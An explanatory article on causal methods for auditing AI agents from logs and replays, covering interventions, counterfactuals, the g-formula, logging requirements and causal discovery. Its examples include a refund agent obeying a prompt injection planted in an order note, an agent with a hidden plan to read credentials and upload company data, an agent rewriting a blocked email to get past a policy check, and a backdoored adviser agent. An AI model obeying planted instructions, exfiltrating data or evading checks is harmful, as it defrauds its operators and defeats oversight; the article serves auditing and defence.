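# Causal auditing of black-box AI agents: what can be attributed, under which assumptions, and where it fails

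## What it means to say that something caused an agent's action

Causal auditing of AI agents means trying to find out what made an agent act as it did, usually after the action has done some harm. An agent is a system that observes and acts repeatedly over many steps. Most current agents are language models connected to tools such as a database search or a payment system. The auditor may be the company that deployed the agent, the provider of the underlying model, a regulator or an outside researcher. For many auditors the agent is a black box, meaning that they can see its inputs and outputs, and often change its inputs, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each output). They work from a trajectory, which is the ordered record of one run's contexts, actions, tool results and outcome. Their methods come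 from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what happens when someone changes a system from outside.

### The refund and its causes

An online shop runs a customer-support agent. A customer asks about an order, and the agent looks it up. Somebody has planted a sentence in the order's note field telling the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent reads the note, decides to issue the refund even though the shop's policy forbids it, calls the refund tool and writes the customer a polite confirmation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses nearly the same case, but with the instruction in the customer's own message. Putting it in the order note makes it an indirect prompt injection, meaning an instruction that is in material the agent reads and does not come from its user.

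The question "What caused the refund?" can have several kinds of answer. The cause could be an input, such as the note, the customer's message, or the shop's standing instructions to the agent (the system prompt). It could also be a step in the agent's trajectory. If the agent wrote out its reasoning before acting, for example "the parcel arrived damaged, so the customer qualifies", that stated reason is another candidate. Some pattern of activations inside the network also led to the refund call, whether or not anything the agent wrote describes it. These answers can all be true together, since an input can have its effect through a step, and a step through an internal state. But they need different evidence. Showing that the note affected the refund, for example, does not show whether the stated reason did.

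Even the question of which step caused an outcome depends heavily on its wording. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that called the refund tool, because that call follows mechanically from a decision one step earlier. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, counts a step as responsible if replacing it and re-running everything after it changes the outcome. By that criterion the tool call is a cause, because replacing it with a refusal prevents the refund. Shah's basic test instead resamples a step, letting the same agent choose again from the same context, and measures how far the outcomes shift. Once the agent has written down its decision, it will nearly always call the tool again, so resampling the call changes little, while resampling the decision may change a great deal. Replacement identifies the steps at which someone could have stopped the refund,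 and resampling identifies those at which the outcome was still undecided. A report that names "the causal step" without naming the test is therefore ambiguous.

### The agent loop as a set of equations

Such questions need a model in which "change this and leave the rest alone" has a definite meaning. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from DeepMind, wrote the agent loop in this form. At each time step t there are four equations:

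- World: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω). The shop's database, the customer and the payment system, as the agent's last action left them.
- Observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω). What reaches the agent, such as the order record with the note in it.
- Memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω). What the agent carries forward. For a language-model agent this is mostly the text in its context.
- Action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω). A tool call or a message.

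The symbol ω stands for the random seed, which determines every chance event in the run, from the sampling of each word to a tool timing out. Together, ω and the starting state determine the whole run. Déletang and colleagues rewrote ordinary conditional probabilities as functions so that a simulator could rewind a run, change one thing and start a new branch from that point.

They tested the method in six experiments on small agents in grid worlds. They say it also applies to GPT-3, where they expect the harder part to be choosing sensible hypotheses and variables. Shah's version for language-model agents is close to theirs. The state at step k is the exact input the agent decides from (system prompt, tool descriptions, full message history). The model samples an action given that state, and a scoring function maps the finished trajectory to an outcome Y between 0 and 1. In the refund case,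 Y can be 1 if the refund is paid and 0 if it isn't.

The equations also rule out some influences by omission. The world is not an argument of A, so the planted note can affect the refund only through an observation and then the memory. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains that omitting an arrow from a causal diagram assumes there is no direct influence, whereas including one assumes only that there may be. A black-box auditor can call A but cannot inspect how it works. If the provider also hides part of the memory, such as the agent's reasoning or a stored customer profile, the auditor does not know all of A's arguments.

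### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

An association is a pattern in what happened. For example, P(refund | note) is the share of runs that ended in a refund among those where the order carried a planted note. An auditor can calculate it from the logs, but it can badly mislead them about what caused the refunds. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 orders arrived damaged, and that the agent refunds 90% of damaged orders and 5% of the rest. Planted notes have no influence on the agent, but the people who plant them favour damaged orders, adding notes to 100 of the 200 damaged orders and only 20 of the other 800. In the log, 76% of orders with a note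 will then have been refunded, compared with 15% of orders without one. Damage is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Here the auditor adds the note to every order, or removes it from every order, regardless of the state of the goods. In the invented shop the refund rate is 22% in both cases, so the note has no effect on it. Confounding can even reverse the sign of an apparent effect. In an invented drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, yet 25% would survive if everybody were given the drug and 40% if nobody were. The doctors prescribe it mostly to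 patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people show, and resistance keeps those patients alive.

A counterfactual question concerns one run that has already happened: the note was there and the agent issued a refund, but would it have done so without the note? Experiments instead measure how often an agent issues refunds with and without the note. Suppose that a different agent does respond to notes, and that over many fresh runs on the same order it issues a refund 60% of the time with the note and 20% without. Two models fit these rates equally well. In the first, every seed that yields a refund without the note also yields one with it. A third of the refunds made with the note would then have happened anyway, and the note made the difference in the other two thirds. In the second, the note prevents a refund under every seed that would have yielded one without it, and causes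 a refund under other seeds. The note then made the difference in every refund made with it. Because each fresh run draws a new seed, more runs cannot show which model is correct.

In medicine the matter usually ends there, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but software can sometimes be rerun with only one input changed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) estimates what a language-model agent that configures a 5G base station would have reported if the operator had worded the request differently. The method keeps the random numbers behind the agent's word choices, infers the network's hidden conditions from the recorded run, changes the prompt, and reruns everything with the same noise. Over 100 test cases, its average error in predicted throughput was 0.15, against 0.28 for running the system afresh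 with the new prompt. The fresh runs used the "real" network (itself an emulation), while the counterfactual method used only a simplified simulator, so the gain came from holding the original run's randomness fixed. The method requires the agent's random numbers, which few outside auditors will have.

### Paths, and what the data can settle

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. If the planted note leads the agent to write that the customer qualifies, and that sentence leads to the refund call, the sentence is a mediator. The total effect of the note is the change in the refund rate when the auditor removes the note and lets everything after it run normally. The direct effect is the change when the auditor removes the note but keeps the reasoning text as it was, so an effect is direct only relative to a named mediator. If the agent refunds only because of the sentence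 it wrote, the total effect is large and the direct effect is zero. Bareinboim and colleagues express the part of the effect that runs through the mediator as a nested counterfactual. It compares refunds under the reasoning text that the note produces with refunds under the text the agent would have written without the note, keeping the note in place in both cases. This counterfactual belongs to the third level because it combines the world with the note and the world without it.

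In Pearl's definition, a causal quantity is identifiable when all models that satisfy the stated assumptions and match the available data give it the same value. In the invented shop, suppose the log records which goods arrived damaged, and the auditor assumes that nothing else influences both the notes and the refunds. The auditor can then calculate the effect of the note by weighting the refund rate in each group by the group's size: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%, the same as in the experiment. (Over a run of many steps, a similar assumption has to hold at each action.) If the log omits damage, the effect is not identifiable. Pearl says that statistics alone can neither detect nor correct this kind of bias, and that a larger sample does not make the conclusion less sensitive to the causal assumption.

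Two causal models are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data for the auditor but imply different answers to the question asked. The most important example for auditing is the agent's stated reason. The note may have led the agent to write the sentence about damaged goods, which then led it to issue the refund, or the note may have created an internal state that produced both, with the sentence having no effect on the refund. A log of notes, sentences and refunds can look the same in either case, so an auditor can distinguish them only by changing the sentence.

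Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which the hidden part is the agent's beliefs about the world. They construct two internal models for a medical AI that agree on every observed treatment outcome. When a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a set value, the AI would recommend treatment under one model and recommend against it under the other.

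### What the auditor can reach

Which of these questions an auditor can take on depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Causal question it could address at best |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Read past runs | Which inputs go with refunds; whether they cause them, only under assumptions about what the log omits |
| Fresh queries | Send chosen contexts to the model and sample its replies | Which part of the input changes the next action, on average |
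| Control of the test environment | Set what the tools return and run the agent from start to finish | Which feature of the situation drives the outcome, later steps included |
| Replay from a saved state | Restore a run at a chosen step, change or redraw something, run on | Which step mattered; with the noise held fixed as well, what would have happened in this very run |
| Reasoning text | Read it and, where the interface allows, edit it | Whether the action depends on the stated reason; reading alone yields only a hypothesis |
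| Weights and activations | Read and overwrite internal values | Which internal state carries the effect |

Published frameworks use coarser labels and define them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes reasoning text as grey-box access and logs as a separate category, "outside-the-box". In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box access can include reasoning text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count logs, prompts and tool records as grey-box, so their black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and timing. The broad sense of "black-box", everything short of weights and activations, covers the first five rows of the table. Few outsiders get that much access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers still decide what third parties can access,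 and often provide only a query interface.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial adviser agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. Three parties investigate. The firm that deployed the agent has the logs and can replay the parts it controls. It finds that a suspect entry in the agent's document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned training examples, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such techniques give indications and do not prove a cause by themselves. The regulator has only reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, so it can show that the harmful pattern is systematic but not whether it came from the model or from its input. The provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so new queries go to a different function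 A from the one that did the harm. Even the best-designed experiment on the new model is evidence about the old incident only if the two models behave alike.

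## What a log must contain before it can support a causal claim

An auditor with only logs can describe what happened, but even a very large log may not identify any causal effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) used 24,000 trajectories from ActBench, a collection of agent-safety tests, to examine which carriers deliver the planted instructions that lead to unsafe actions. The resulting shares correctly describe the 266 task pairs that had labels, but the data cannot separate how the benchmark's builders constructed the tasks from how the agents responded. The paper therefore does not claim that instructions arriving through a service differ in effect from those arriving locally.

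Estimating a causal effect from a log requires assumptions. Statisticians worked these out for patients treated repeatedly, where each treatment decision depends on how the patient responded to the last one. An agent's run has the same structure, since each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

### The assumptions

*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) states three assumptions for two time points: consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding at each step. An auditor who pools many runs of an agent also needs the agent and its environment to stay the same.

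Consistency means that the outcome observed after an action is the outcome that would have followed if someone had set that action from outside. It fails when one label in the log covers several different actions. Suppose the refund agent sometimes asks a manager for approval, and the log has the same entry whether the request reached the manager or timed out. Then there is no single "effect of asking" to estimate. Missing tool results often cause this problem, because a call logged without its result does not show whether anything happened.

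Positivity requires that the agent had some chance of taking each action under comparison in every situation considered. Language-model agents often violate it, because at many steps they do the same thing nearly every time. If the refund agent asks for approval whenever it sees a fraud warning, no log, however long, contains a run in which it saw the warning and proceeded without asking. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, measure positivity at each step by rerunning a coding agent several times from the same point and checking how much its next action varies. Some steps vary and others do not, even within one run. Where the action never varies, they substitute a different one and execute it, which is an experiment rather than an analysis of the log. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, warns that resampling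 such a step always gives an effect of exactly zero, however decisive the step was, so this zero means only that the effect was not measured.

An auditor can sometimes avoid violating positivity by asking a more modest question. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* (2021) points out that interventions defined relative to existing behaviour may not violate it. To estimate what would happen if the agent never asked for approval, the auditor needs runs that don't exist for situations where the agent always asks. Estimating the effect of halving the odds of asking doesn't require those runs, because halving the odds changes nothing in situations where the agent always does the same thing.

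The assumption of no unmeasured confounding at each step means that, among runs with the same recorded history, the agent's next action is unrelated to how the run would have ended under either action. *gfoRmula* (2019), which describes a software package for these methods, notes that this assumption should hold in an experiment that randomizes treatment at every step, even if the treatment probabilities depend on the history so far. It fails when a log omits a confounder.

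Stability fails when a provider updates the model without notice. Suppose the new version asks for approval more often, and the shop tightens its refund limits in the same week. Harm falls as approvals rise. If the log records neither the model version nor the change in limits, approval looks more effective than it was. Runs also stop being independent when the agent keeps one memory for all its customers, because what it stores in one run can change what it does in the next.

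### Why the full context matters

If a log contains the whole context a language model acted on, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding can come close to being true. The assumption is usually hard to justify for human decisions, because a doctor may prescribe partly on the impression that a patient looks ill and never write that impression down. For a language model, the context fixes the probability of every possible action, and the sampler's random numbers then pick one. He et al. call this "sequential randomization by construction". As the equations of the agent loop imply, hidden facts such as the customer's honesty can influence the choice only through the context. If two runs reach a step with identical contexts and the agent acts differently, the sampler alone made the difference, as a coin toss would in a clinical trial.

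Their proof requires that the log determine the context, that the sampler's noise be independent of the task and the environment, and that the environment be replayable. They checked the first and third conditions on their own coding agents. No run had compacted its context (replaced older material with a summary to save space), and they found the environment fully replayable after executing 100 actions three more times each. They assume that the sampler's noise is independent, which traces alone cannot test.

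The argument covers only the agent's own choices. To estimate the effect of the planted note, an auditor still has to consider why the people who plant notes picked those orders.

Logs of deployed agents also tend to lack part of the context. Compaction can remove material that influenced a choice, which He and colleagues treat as a failure of identification rather than a small loss of accuracy. A provider may insert a stored customer profile on its own servers, where the firm running the agent never sees it. Hidden reasoning does less damage if the agent discards it after each step, because it is then part of the random process that turns a context into an action. If the reasoning stays in the context, it can influence both the request for approval and the agent's later actions, which makes it an unmeasured confounder if the auditor cannot see it.

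*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 1995) describes someone in a similar position, who has to take over a production plant after watching an expert run it. The newcomer knows which dials the expert consults but cannot see the readings on some of them, and those readings may be confounders. The paper shows that the effect of an action is still identifiable if recorded variables that the action does not influence block every back-door path, meaning every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. For example, if the stored customer profile influences the request for approval only through a risk score, and the log contains the score, the auditor can adjust for the score instead of the profile.

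Even a complete log contains hardly any pairs of runs to compare, because contexts can be many thousands of words long and almost never repeat. The auditor can rerun the agent from recorded contexts or group the contexts by a few features, such as whether a warning appeared. Grouping reintroduces confounding if the agent reacted to something that the features omit and that also predicts harm.

Some studies rely on randomness across whole runs instead. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, and assumes that the random seed is unrelated to how the run would turn out under different paths. As a check, it compares the first tool calls of the two groups and finds no detectable difference. This supports the assumption for the first call, but it is weaker evidence about later departures from the usual path, because a tool error halfway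 through could both push the agent off the path and cause the task to fail.

### The g-formula for two steps

The statistician James Robins's g-formula is the standard way to combine these assumptions. The "g" refers to generalized treatment regimes, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

Consider an invented version of the refund agent. A customer claims that goods arrived damaged. The agent either asks for a photo (A₀ = 0) or accepts the claim without one (A₀ = 1), with equal chance. The shop's fraud check then may or may not return a warning (L = 1 or 0). Asking for a photo puts off some dishonest customers, so the warning appears with probability 0.2 after a request for a photo and 0.6 otherwise. Next the agent decides whether to ask a manager for approval (A₁ = 1), which it does with probability 0.9 after a warning and 0.1 without one. Harm (Y = 1)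 means that the shop pays a claim it should have refused. For simplicity, the photo matters only through the warning, and the probability of harm is as follows:

| | Agent asks for approval | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| No warning | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The agent asks for approval mainly when the claim is suspicious. A warning had appeared in 86% of the runs in which it asked and in 7% of the others. In the raw log, harm followed 18% of the runs in which it asked and 24% of those in which it did not, but this small difference may not show how much approval helps, because the agent asked in the more suspicious cases.

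Y(a₀, a₁) is the outcome a run would have had if someone had set its two actions to a₀ and a₁. We want to express the average of this outcome, E[Y(a₀, a₁)], in terms of quantities in the log.

1. The agent's first choice is random, so runs with A₀ = a₀ are representative of all runs: E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀].
2. Split those runs by whether a warning appeared: the average becomes Σₗ P(L = l | A₀ = a₀) × E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, L = l].
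3. Among runs with the same first action and the same warning status, the second choice is also random. The auditor can therefore look only at runs in which the agent actually chose a₁. Positivity guarantees that there are some.
4. In those runs, consistency makes Y(a₀, a₁) equal to the recorded outcome Y.

The result is the g-formula for two steps:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σₗ P(L = l | A₀ = a₀) × E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L = l, A₁ = a₁]

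If the agent skips the photo and asks for approval, for example, the harm rate is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The four combinations come out as follows:

| | Always ask for approval | Never ask |
|---|---|---|
| Photo requested (A₀ = 0) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| No photo (A₀ = 1) | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The two first actions are equally likely, and averaging over them gives a harm rate of 11% if the agent always asks for approval and 44% if it never does. Approval therefore cuts harm by three quarters, whereas the apparent reduction in the raw log was only from 24% to 18%.

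For this second action, ordinary adjustment for the warning gives the same answer. A warning appears in 40% of all runs, so the rates are 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11 and 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.44. For the first action, the same adjustment hides the effect. Skipping the photo raises harm from 20% to 23% when the agent makes its approval decisions as usual, and from 32% to 56% when it never asks for approval. But among runs with a warning, harm is 26% whether or not the agent asked for a photo, and among runs without a warning it is 18.5% either way, so an auditor who compares runs with the same warning status would conclude that the photo makes no difference.

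The warning is a confounder for the second action and a consequence of the first, so holding it fixed removes the path through which the first action works. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that holding it fixed can also create a spurious association if something unrecorded influences both the warning and the harm. The g-formula avoids these problems by weighting each warning status by how often it follows the chosen first action, P(L | A₀), rather than how often it occurs overall. In a medical example in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, using the overall frequency gives a risk of 0.59 instead of the true 0.66.

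The formula also works for rules that react to events, such as "ask for approval only after a warning". Under that rule, harm is 20% with or without the photo, so the rule cancels the effect of the first action, though always asking leads to less harm. For longer runs, the auditor repeats the splitting at every step and needs a model of what the agent observes at each one. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* notes that this becomes harder when several measurements arrive at each step. An agent may receive pages of text, and the auditor has to choose features of that text before applying the formula.

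### When an assumption fails

When the assumptions don't determine a single value for an effect, the data may still limit it to a range, which is called partial identification. Suppose the refund agent always asks for approval after a warning, so the log has no runs with a warning and no request. The harm rate in such runs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Never asking would then lead to harm in at least 0.6 × 0.20 = 12% of runs, if none of the 40% of runs with a warning ended in harm, and at most 12% + 40% = 52%, if all of them did. Always asking leads to harm in 11% of runs. The auditor can conclude that always asking reduces harm by between 1 and 41 percentage points compared with never asking.

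The ranges are much wider if the log omits the warning altogether. The agent asked for approval in 42% of runs, and 7.5% of all runs had both a request and harm. Nothing in the log shows how the other 58% would have ended if the agent had asked, so the harm rate under "always ask" lies between 7.5% and 65.5%. By the same reasoning the rate under "never ask" lies between 14% and 56%. Asking could therefore lower the harm rate by 48.5 points or raise it by 51.5. For a yes-or-no action and outcome, such bounds always include zero unless the auditor adds an assumption. (A related technique bounds how an agent will behave in settings it has not yet met.)

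Sensitivity analysis instead estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn a result, often using a measure called the E-value. In the raw log, harm is 1.35 times as common without approval as with it, which gives an E-value of 1.35 + √(1.35 × 0.35), or about 2.0. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it were associated with both the approval decision and the harm by a factor of two, but a factor weaker on both counts could not. The warning is far stronger, since it is about twelve times as common in runs where the agent asked and multiplies the risk of harm by four. Its bias goes the other way and hides most of the benefit of approval, but an auditor could not know this if the log omitted the warning. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding* extends the E-value to treatments and confounders that change over time, as they do in an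 agent log.

### Withholding a verdict

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) builds these ideas into a check that runs before an agent takes an action that would change something, such as adding an index to a database. The checker uses a causal graph that people committed to in advance to test whether the log identifies the action's effect, through back-door adjustment or a related method based on a recorded mediator. If it does, the checker estimates the effect and a lower confidence bound. It approves the action only if the bound is above a set threshold and the cost is acceptable, and otherwise rejects it. If the effect is not identifiable, the checker issues no certificate, and either calls for an experiment if the action is cheap and reversible or abstains if it isn't.

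In Rovai's example, the graph shows query volume and write volume as the only common causes of adding an index and of the time saved. Adjusting for both gives an estimated saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85, and the checker approves. If the graph allowed for one hidden common cause, the same numbers would not be certified. A certificate records the graph, the assumptions, the identification argument, the estimate with its lower bound, a fingerprint of the data and a limit on potential harm, so an auditor can later see what the approval depended on.

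Rovai tested the checker on 1,890 simulated decisions. In 840 of them, a hidden confounder reversed the apparent sign of the effect. The checker approved no harmful action in either group, whereas a simple policy filter that relied on the observed association approved harmful actions in 28.3% of the 840. In those 840 cases, the checker outperformed a rule that always refuses only when it had experimental data. It scored 2.23 on Rovai's utility scale with the experiments and 0.99 without them, because it then refused every action. The experiments were ideal, since the simulator supplied perfectly randomized data. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that anyone diagnosing a failure treat an attribution from logs as a hypothesis and test it with repeated interventions.

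The guarantee also depends on the graph being correct. Rovai tested faulty graphs by marking recorded confounders as hidden, which makes the checker more conservative. That test does not cover the more dangerous error of leaving a hidden common cause out of the graph. Somebody who knows the system has to supply the graph, unless an algorithm learns it from logs, which requires further assumptions.

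### What to record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what agent logs should contain. According to the paper, a log should let an auditor establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. For each step, it should record the type of action, the input, the output, the time and the surrounding context, such as who delegated the task and whether anyone approved it.

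A log must record enough to reconstruct an action, not only that the action happened. It can have an entry for every database call and still omit the queries and the returned data. If a rule depends on a field that the log never captures, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. The log must also include blocked attempts. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets approval for the second version. If the log has only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the first version was approved, the agent revised the message to comply, or the agent was trying to get round the check.

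Nian and colleagues grade logs by their protection against tampering, from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to digitally signed. Signing a log later does not show that it was unaltered before. Keeping good records need not add much delay. A tool that intercepts each call, checks it against policy and writes a signed entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The same research group built that tool and has not yet shown a complete audit of a single deployed system.

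These requirements are for deciding compliance and responsibility, and a log can meet them without supporting a causal estimate. Nian and colleagues ask for policy-relevant actions and their circumstances, not everything the model read. The identification argument of He and colleagues requires the exact context at each decision, including the system prompt, any inserted memories and any summary that replaced older text. To check stability, the auditor also needs the model version, the sampling settings and the version of every tool. The probability the model assigned to its chosen action, where the provider reveals it, helps the auditor assess positivity. Mahale would add the random numbers behind each choice, so a later analyst can distinguish a step that had no effect from one whose effects happened to cancel out in that run.

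European law does not yet require such a record. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has let people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions demand an explanation from the organization that used the system. The Act's logging requirement for those systems was due to apply from the same day, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. Even then, as Mahale reads the Act, the required documents will describe how a system's parts fit together in general and list events over its lifetime, but will not record how the parts interacted in any particular decision.

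## Causal models fitted to logs over time

Causal discovery algorithms estimate the causal graph from the log, so nobody has to supply it. The order of steps in the log rules out some graphs, because a later event cannot have caused an earlier one. But order does not show whether the earlier event had any effect on the later one, so the algorithms have to infer that from whether earlier events help predict later ones.

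The auditor first turns each trajectory into a table with one row per step. The columns might record whether a tool returned an error, whether the agent read a file, and how long its message was. Anything without a column is a hidden variable to the algorithm, even if it appears in the raw text.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

A series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past gives. The economist Clive Granger proposed the idea in 1969. In its simplest form, the auditor fits two regressions, with k running from 1 to a chosen number of past steps:

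- With Y's past only: Yₜ = a + Σₖ bₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ
- With X's past as well: Yₜ = a′ + Σₖ b′ₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ cₖXₜ₋ₖ + e′ₜ

The strength of the link is G = ln[Var(e) / Var(e′)], which is zero if X's past does not reduce the prediction error.

Suppose one agent writes code and another tests it. If long messages from the first agent predict test failures one step later, even after allowing for earlier failures, then message length Granger-causes the failures. But a difficult task could cause both the long messages and the failures, in which case shortening the messages would not prevent the failures.

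Transfer entropy applies the same idea without assuming a linear relationship:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ, y⁻, x⁻) log₂[p(yₜ | y⁻, x⁻) / p(yₜ | y⁻)]

Here y⁻ and x⁻ are the recent pasts of the two series, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. T is the average number of bits that X's past adds to the prediction of Y's next value. For normally distributed variables, it is equivalent to Granger's measure. If the log contains a third series, an auditor can remove its influence by adding its past to both sides of either comparison.

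### How PCMCI+ builds a graph

Adding every other series quickly becomes impractical. With 20 columns and 10 past steps, each regression has 200 coefficients. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, points out this problem and also that Granger's method cannot handle influence within a single time step. His algorithm, PCMCI+, which relies on tests of conditional independence, addresses both problems. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other.

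In an invented log from the refund agent, the payment tool sometimes times out (E). A timeout makes the agent more likely to retry at the next step (R), and a retry makes a duplicate refund more likely at the step after that (D). Timeouts have no other effect on duplicates.

1. **Set-up.** The auditor chooses the longest delay to consider, a test of independence and a significance level. Every variable at every delay starts out as a possible cause of every variable in the present.
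2. **Select lagged parents.** For each variable, the algorithm tests every earlier candidate on its own and drops those with no association. It then tests each survivor again given the strongest other candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. Duplicates are associated with retries one step ago and with timeouts two steps ago. Given the retry, the timeout adds nothing, so the algorithm drops it. The survivors form a set B(Dₜ).
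3. **Test again with both pasts fixed.** The algorithm now adds all pairs of variables within the same step. For each remaining pair, an earlier (or simultaneous) variable Xₜ₋τ and a present variable Yₜ, it tests whether Xₜ₋τ and Yₜ are independent given S, B(Yₜ) without Xₜ₋τ itself, and B(Xₜ₋τ). S is a set of variables from the same step as Yₜ, and the algorithm tries different choices of S. If any choice makes the pair independent, the link goes.
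4. **Orient the links.** Arrows between steps run from earlier to later. Within a step, the algorithm looks for patterns that fit only one direction. If X and Z are both linked to Y but not to each other, and they are independent without conditioning on Y, then both arrows must point into Y. Further rules orient some of the remaining links, and the rest stay without a direction.

Holding both pasts fixed matters because most series resemble their own recent values. Two agents whose messages both grow longer during a run will look connected even if neither reads the other's messages. The older PC algorithm, from which PCMCI+ takes its general plan, tests many more combinations of conditions. In Runge's simulated example it discarded true links because of this persistence, and the missing links then let false ones into the graph. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series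 Data* (2023) reports that PCMCI+ does better than PC when series are strongly persistent and about equally well when they are not. (In October 2026 Runge corrected the rule for when step 2 stops. He says that the correction does not affect the main theorem or the numerical results.)

The theorem guarantees that PCMCI+ finds the right graph, apart from the direction of links it cannot orient, if the independence tests never err and several assumptions hold. The log must include every common cause of the recorded variables (causal sufficiency). Each variable must be independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes (the Markov condition). Every independence in the data must come from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel (faithfulness). The mechanisms must stay the same over time (stationarity), and the longest delay considered must be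 at least as long as the longest real delay.

### A hidden plan

Causal sufficiency is the hardest of these to defend for an AI agent, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that in 20% of runs an agent has a plan to send data out of the company, and that nothing in the log reveals it. The agent reads a credentials file with probability 0.9 if it has the plan and 0.1 otherwise. Later it uploads data to an outside server with probability 0.8 if it has the plan and 0.05 otherwise. Reading the file has no effect on the upload. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

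| | Agent reads the file | Agent does not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 180 runs, 144 uploads | 20 runs, 16 uploads |
| No plan | 80 runs, 4 uploads | 720 runs, 36 uploads |
| All runs | 260 runs, 148 uploads (57%) | 740 runs, 52 uploads (7%) |

If someone forces the agent to read the credentials file in every run, the upload rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%. Blocking the file in every run gives the same rate. An auditor who sees only the bottom row would probably conclude, wrongly, that reading the file leads to uploads. A company that blocked the file in the hope of reducing uploads to 7% would see no change.

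All of the methods above detect a link between the file read and the upload. Knowing whether the agent read the file reduces the variance of the prediction error by 30%. The transfer entropy is 0.19 bits, out of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether an upload will happen. PCMCI+ finds no recorded variable that makes the read and the upload independent, so it draws an arrow from the read to the upload.

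If the log did record the plan, the algorithm would remove the arrow, because the agent uploads in 80% of the runs with a plan whether or not it read the file. An imperfect record helps much less. Suppose the agent mentions the plan in its written reasoning in half of the runs that have one, regardless of whether it reads the file, and never in the others. Among runs with no mention, the agent still uploads in 45% of those where it read the file and 6% of those where it didn't.

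Some algorithms drop the assumption of causal sufficiency. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) describes one of them, LPCMCI, as suitable for data with hidden confounders. LPCMCI cannot solve this example either, because an agent with no hidden plan would produce the same log of reads and uploads if reading the file itself raised its upload rate from 7% to 57%. With these two columns, any algorithm can correctly report only that the link may come from a hidden cause.

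### Adding randomness to the agents' actions

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) applies PCMCI+ to simulated teams of two to four agents with hidden intentions to learn how the environment responds to their actions. The tasks include letting another agent pass. With probability σ, Ghosh replaces an agent's usual choice with a random one. At σ = 0, the agents behave deterministically and the data cannot separate the effects of their actions from their intentions.

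The errors in the learned graph fell steadily as σ rose. When Ghosh then tested the models on agents that behaved adversarially, prediction errors fell by up to a factor of 100. Most of this improvement came from the randomization, which is an intervention, and the graph contributed little. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better, but this association disappeared among models trained at the same σ. A model with no graph predicted as well from the same data, although the graph helped when agents saw only part of the environment or when the layout was new.

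Ghosh also assumes that an intention affects only the actions taken at one moment, and that the environment takes at least one step to respond. The method can therefore discard all links within a step, since hidden intent could have produced them. A plan that leads to a read now and an upload later violates the first assumption.

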